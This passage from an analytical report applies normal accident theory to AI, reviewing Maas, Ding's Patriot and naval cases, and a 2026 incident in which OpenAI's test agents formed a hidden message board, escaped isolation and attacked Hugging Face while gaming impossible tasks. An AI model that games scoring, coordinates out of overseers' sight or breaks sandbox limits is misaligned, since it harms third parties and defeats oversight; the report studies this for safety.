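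Maas also notes that accidents which are both unforeseeable and inevitable raise "interesting problems" for liability and disaster insurance, but he leaves these problems open. Liability for negligence depends on whether someone failed to take reasonable care. After a normal accident, everyone involved may be able to say they took reasonable care, because nobody could have foreseen that particular combination of faults. The victim then gets nothing, or the court looks for someone who could have intervened, most obviously the operator.

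Strict liability, which makes a company pay without proof of carelessness, would avoid that search. It would also give companies a reason to loosen the coupling, since they would bear accident costs that they now partly pass on to others. But it would discourage some useful systems, and where several companies' systems interact, someone would still have to decide how much each company pays.

Insurance could spread the cost, but only if insurers can estimate it. Suppose 1,000 companies each face a 1 per cent risk of an accident every year. If their accidents are independent, an insurer can expect about ten claims a year and set its prices to cover them. If all 1,000 use a model with the same flaw, and the flaw causes every accident, there may be no claims for decades and then 1,000 at once. The average number of claims a year is the same in both cases, but a small insurer would go bankrupt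 in the second. Varied designs would therefore make AI easier to insure, though Maas does not make this argument for them.

### AI as a fail-safe

At the end of the paper, Maas asks whether new generations of AI could become more reliable monitors and fail-safes by spotting "signatures of failure" in other AI systems. He also imagines a "super-fail-safe" that might let either the system or its operator fail alone but would reliably prevent both from failing at once. He is not optimistic, and his last sentence is that "the error always gets through".

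A monitor that only raises an alarm can miss a fault or add to the noise in the control room, but an AI agent that also repairs faults can do more damage. Boris Tane proposes that AI agents should deal with software failures first and call a person only when they are stuck, and he has founded a company on this idea. Responding in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, the software reliability writer Lorin Hochstein (2026) expects this to work in many cases. To make repairs, however, the agents need permission to change the system without asking anyone.

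Hochstein predicts that the agents will one day meet a failure they cannot handle and make it worse by trying to fix it. The engineers who step in will have to understand the original fault and everything the agents have done to it, perhaps while the agents are still making changes. Hochstein does not think better models will remove the danger, because he expects their behaviour to become harder to predict. As evidence that agents already act unexpectedly, he points to the 2026 security incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

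This is a forecast, and human engineers also make failures worse, as the operators at Three Mile Island did. But Hochstein gives a reason to treat repair differently from simpler safeguards. He argues that a control system must be complex to handle a wide range of failures, and that this complexity makes its behaviour harder for people to follow. A device that halts the process can be much simpler. Where stopping is safe, an AI monitor that can halt a system and alert a person would keep more of the slack Maas wants than an agent that can rebuild the system.

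## How later writers extended and tested the argument

Later writers on AI accidents and military software cite Maas's paper, though often for a single sentence. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) draw on it more in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*. They agree that Perrow's theory applies to AI and add two properties, availability and incompleteness, to complexity and coupling.

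### Availability and incompleteness

Availability is how easily people can obtain and run a technology. Few organisations can build a nuclear reactor, but anyone with basic programming skills can make an app for a voice assistant. Incompleteness means that an AI system is usually accurate only up to some level, and may do worse on data unlike its training data. Bianchi and colleagues ask whether anyone would accept a nuclear plant that worked correctly 80 per cent of the time, and answer that it depends on the consequences of failure.

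Incompleteness is a bigger problem when decisions are made faster. At an error rate of 2 per cent, a clerk who decides 50 applications a day makes one mistake a day, while a model that decides 50,000 makes 1,000.

Both additions give reasons to expect more accidents, but not more normal accidents, because a wrong answer is still a single component failing. Of the two, availability matters more for regulation, because a regulator can inspect every company that runs a reactor but not everyone who runs a language model.

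Maas thought in 2018 that some uses of AI might already be more tightly coupled than a nuclear reactor, but Bianchi and colleagues wrote that AI models were "not tightly coupled", because few systems fed one model's output into another. On Perrow's grid, they placed current AI near universities and expected future AI to move towards nuclear plants. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since Maas was thinking of programs tied to markets and weapons, while Bianchi and colleagues were thinking of models tied to each other. They also depart from their own premise when they describe voice assistants as tightly coupled to payment services, giving the example of children who ordered toys through Alexa without their parents knowing.

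Their prediction has held up well now that companies build chains of AI agents. Their main example of a remedy is a confirmation screen that appears before a language model operates a car's controls. The screen adds slack only if the driver has time to read it.

### Ding's military cases

In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding tests how well normal accident theory explains accidents that military software has already helped to cause. He quotes Maas's prediction that normal accidents will be "particularly acute in military AI applications".

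Ding compares three explanations. If Perrow is right, investigators should find new and unexpected interactions between parts of the system. If the high reliability school is right, they should find crews who lacked training or units that failed to learn. Ding's own explanation concerns how the software was developed years earlier. American defence contractors have usually followed the "waterfall" model, a fixed sequence from requirements through design to testing. Soldiers and sailors first try the product near the end, when it costs too much to change the basic design. On this view, investigators should find hazards that users could have pointed out long before.

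Maas's example of the Patriot air defence system supports more than one of these explanations. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units had three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements. On 23 March a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado and killed both crew members. Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. About a week later, a Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18C and killed the pilot. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, counts two incidents in 11 engagements, probably because no Patriot fired at the F-16.

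The F/A-18C case fits Perrow's theory well. When Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create "ghost tracks", false signs of a ballistic missile. According to Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, commanders had put the launchers on standby after the Tornado incident so that they could take a second look before firing. When a ghost track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only that they prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher fires unless someone stops it. The missile searched for a target that did not exist and found the F/A-18C. The precaution added after the first accident contributed to the second, much as Maas warns that safeguards can.

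The other two incidents look more preventable. The Patriot system mistook the Tornado for a missile that homes in on radars, and the crew had about a minute to decide. Testers had already found that the system could make this mistake, but nobody had corrected it or trained crews to expect it. Pilots knew Patriot radars often locked on to friendly aircraft. A Pentagon advisory panel found that the equipment for telling friend from foe had performed poorly in training exercises too, and was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a fix.

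Hawley had warned in 1992 that the Army was heading for trouble if it relied on automatic mode, and an investigator later told him that his paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the invasion. His warning shows that the tight coupling was partly a choice. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. It had a reason to choose automation, since ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control each step of the response. The warning does not refute Perrow, who never denied that people can predict accidents in general, and Hawley could hardly have predicted the mix-up over the launchers.

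An earlier Patriot failure was clearly not a normal accident. In 1991 a battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The timing lost precision if the computer ran too long without a restart. Specialists knew about the fault and had already written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they doubted that crews would leave the computer running that long, though the crews could have told them that this happened.

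Ding finds similar problems at sea. The Stanley Center attributed the Vincennes misidentification to the ship's Aegis system, but Ding attributes it to the radar operators, noting that Aegis correctly showed the airliner climbing while the crew reported that it was descending. The display did not show the rate of climb, so operators had to compare successive readings themselves. An engineer with combat experience had argued unsuccessfully for adding the rate to the display. Some evidence here supports Perrow too, because the computer may have reassigned the airliner's tracking number to another aircraft during the encounter. Ding replies that developers should have anticipated this and added an alert.

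In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The destroyer's touch-screen controls allowed crew in different parts of the ship to take over the steering, which left them confused about who controlled what. The Navy had not consulted its own experts on how people use equipment. When it surveyed crews after the collision, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

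Ding's fourth case is a success. During the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, the US Air Force scheduled flights with software that its programmers had developed with repeated feedback from users. When the number of flights overloaded the software, the programmers worked with those users to make several repairs within 12 hours.

The sample is only four cases, all of them American, and none involves machine learning. The Kabul evacuation lasted 17 days, and a scheduling error there would usually have done less harm than a mistaken missile launch. Early feedback also depends on users noticing that something is wrong. A pilot can tell when a radar locks on, but someone using a neural network may not notice that the network has produced the right answer for a bad reason.

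Ding also concedes that procurement can be why armed forces end up with complex, tightly coupled systems. Late feedback may therefore help create the conditions for Perrow's accidents, and both explanations can be true of the same system. Still, Ding's cases give investigators good reason to look for an ignored warning before they call an accident normal.

### Reliable organisations or safer designs

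Ding wants to change how armed forces buy software. Dietterich, a computer scientist, concentrates on the organisations that use AI, and argues that people and AI together must work as a high reliability organisation. They should study near misses, seek several interpretations of each odd event and practise improvising responses to the unexpected. He would let anyone halt operations, and would even let an AI system do so if it detected overconfidence or inattention in the human team.

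Dietterich also says that nobody should deploy AI where the people around it cannot achieve high reliability. At 15 public events, South Wales Police's face recognition system found 234 people with outstanding warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms, so about 91 per cent of its alarms were false. Dietterich thinks the force could still use it reliably if officers checked every alarm, but an officer with a body camera who is confronting an armed suspect has no time to do so.

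Like Perrow, Dietterich would keep a technology out of some settings altogether. His advice about near misses is open to Maas's objection that people may not recognise them in opaque AI.

System safety, which *Unsafe at any AUC* applies to AI, starts with the dangerous state that engineers want to prevent. For the Patriot, that could be a launcher that fires because someone has told it to get ready. Even if they knew nothing about ghost tracks, engineers could have required a separate command to fire, although the extra step would have slowed the response to a real missile. Ding cites a study of military aviation which found that 70 to 90 per cent of safety decisions come at the concept stage, so it makes sense to look for hazards that early.

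In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) apply the idea of safety as control to recent incidents involving AI agents. They ask who could have restrained the agent, who controlled its surroundings, who protected the target, and whether each could actually have stepped in. Deciding which states are dangerous, however, is harder for an agent that can write its own programs than for a missile launcher.

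### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well agents can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and OpenAI ran it without some of the safeguards in its products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were meant to work in isolation, with no internet access, but they could all fetch software from the same internal repository. Some discovered that they could leave each other messages there, then found flaws in the repository that gave them a route to the internet.

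*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted for the AI evaluator METR and the research group Redwood Research, examined the agents' records. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and had found a way to produce the required answers without solving them, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check their method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. According to OpenAI, the program did not check the method at all, so the attack gained them nothing.

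Within weeks, the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applied Perrow's term to the case. It compares the case to the Morris worm, a student's program that spread out of control in 1988 and led to the creation of a computer emergency response team. The commentary argues that society should learn from such accidents, but does not examine how complex or tightly coupled OpenAI's system was. Nobody appears to have applied Maas's paper to the incident, so the assessment below is this report's own.

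The incident involved interactive complexity. OpenAI set up the repository to supply software, but it also became a message board and a way out to the internet. As with the oil on the *Dauntless Colocotronis*, no designer had intended the connection. OpenAI rebuilt the repository in early July, which wiped the message board, but agents it had trained while the old board existed created a new one the day after testing resumed. The attack also depended on faults elsewhere. Hugging Face users had exposed their login credentials, and Lemieux and Abouzeid report that Hugging Face's security system detected the attack but did not rate it as serious enough to alert the staff on call.

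Perrow's theory fits the agents' pursuit of a goal less well, because they kept searching for ways round each barrier, which a faulty component such as a stuck valve does not do. If a barrier gives way to one attempt in a thousand, and 1,200 agents each try once, independently, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70 per cent. That agent can then tell the others how it did so. An estimate of the risk based on random faults will therefore be badly wrong. Maas's military argument, in which an opponent deliberately looks for weaknesses, is a better guide, although here the opponent was the system OpenAI was testing.

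The agents also recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. One agent held off running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Perrow's theory was not designed for components that, like these agents, recognise a limit and then cross it.

There is also strong evidence that OpenAI could have prevented the attack, because its technical report describes several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and gaining forbidden access to the internet. On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to agents that were using the repository as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the repository had crashed, responders found that someone or something had taken control of it. Testing resumed two days later. OpenAI accepts that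 some early signals could have led to a faster response, but says the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand the significance of the messages.

In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, the former OpenAI safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf says basic engineering practices "could have perfectly prevented this incident". "Perfectly" may be too strong, since the agents used previously unknown flaws, but OpenAI could have stopped the test without knowing about them. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) has since reproduced the first step, in which agents that cannot finish a task ask for help on a channel nobody assigned to them. OpenAI might have found this behaviour through its own experiments, though the researchers who reproduced it knew what to look for.

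Coupling is the weakest part of the case for a normal accident. Lemieux and Abouzeid write that the test environment, the repository and Hugging Face were more tightly coupled than modelled. They are right that the systems had more connections than OpenAI realised, but OpenAI also had plenty of slack, unlike the operators at Three Mile Island. Eleven days passed between the appearance of the agents' new message board and the alert that led OpenAI to discover the attack, and a company can stop a test at any time without causing an emergency.

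The incident therefore began in the complex but loosely coupled cell of Perrow's grid. The agents' first contact with each other in May was the kind of unforeseen interaction he describes. By July, OpenAI staff had seen the message board at least twice, and the attack was closer to a preventable management failure.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, published in September 2026, offers another way to understand such failures by comparing AI companies with the organisations behind the Challenger, Three Mile Island and Boeing 737 MAX accidents. In each case it finds pressure to deliver, false confidence from past success, information that did not reach decision-makers, and weak independent oversight. It calls its account of Three Mile Island complementary to Perrow's, because staff had grown used to improvised fixes before the faults combined. It cites the Hugging Face incident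 as evidence that its concerns are no longer hypothetical.

OpenAI's decision to let the June test continue could be a case of people getting used to a danger. But the leaders in July could not have grown used to a message board whose importance they had not grasped. If OpenAI's account is accurate, the information failed to reach the right people, which is only one of the four mechanisms. Lemieux and Abouzeid call normalisation of deviance a hypothesis in this case, because a single episode at each company cannot show repeated acceptance. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* also notes that its evidence fits companies that are learning. It proposes to test this by checking whether companies revise their safety policies in response to new safety findings or in response to their competitors.

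According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, OpenAI now requires responders to pause any activity that they cannot clear within 30 minutes. The rule uses slack that OpenAI already had, and responders can follow it without working out what the agents are doing. On 27 June, however, the rule would have stopped the test only if the responders had doubted that the activity was safe to continue.
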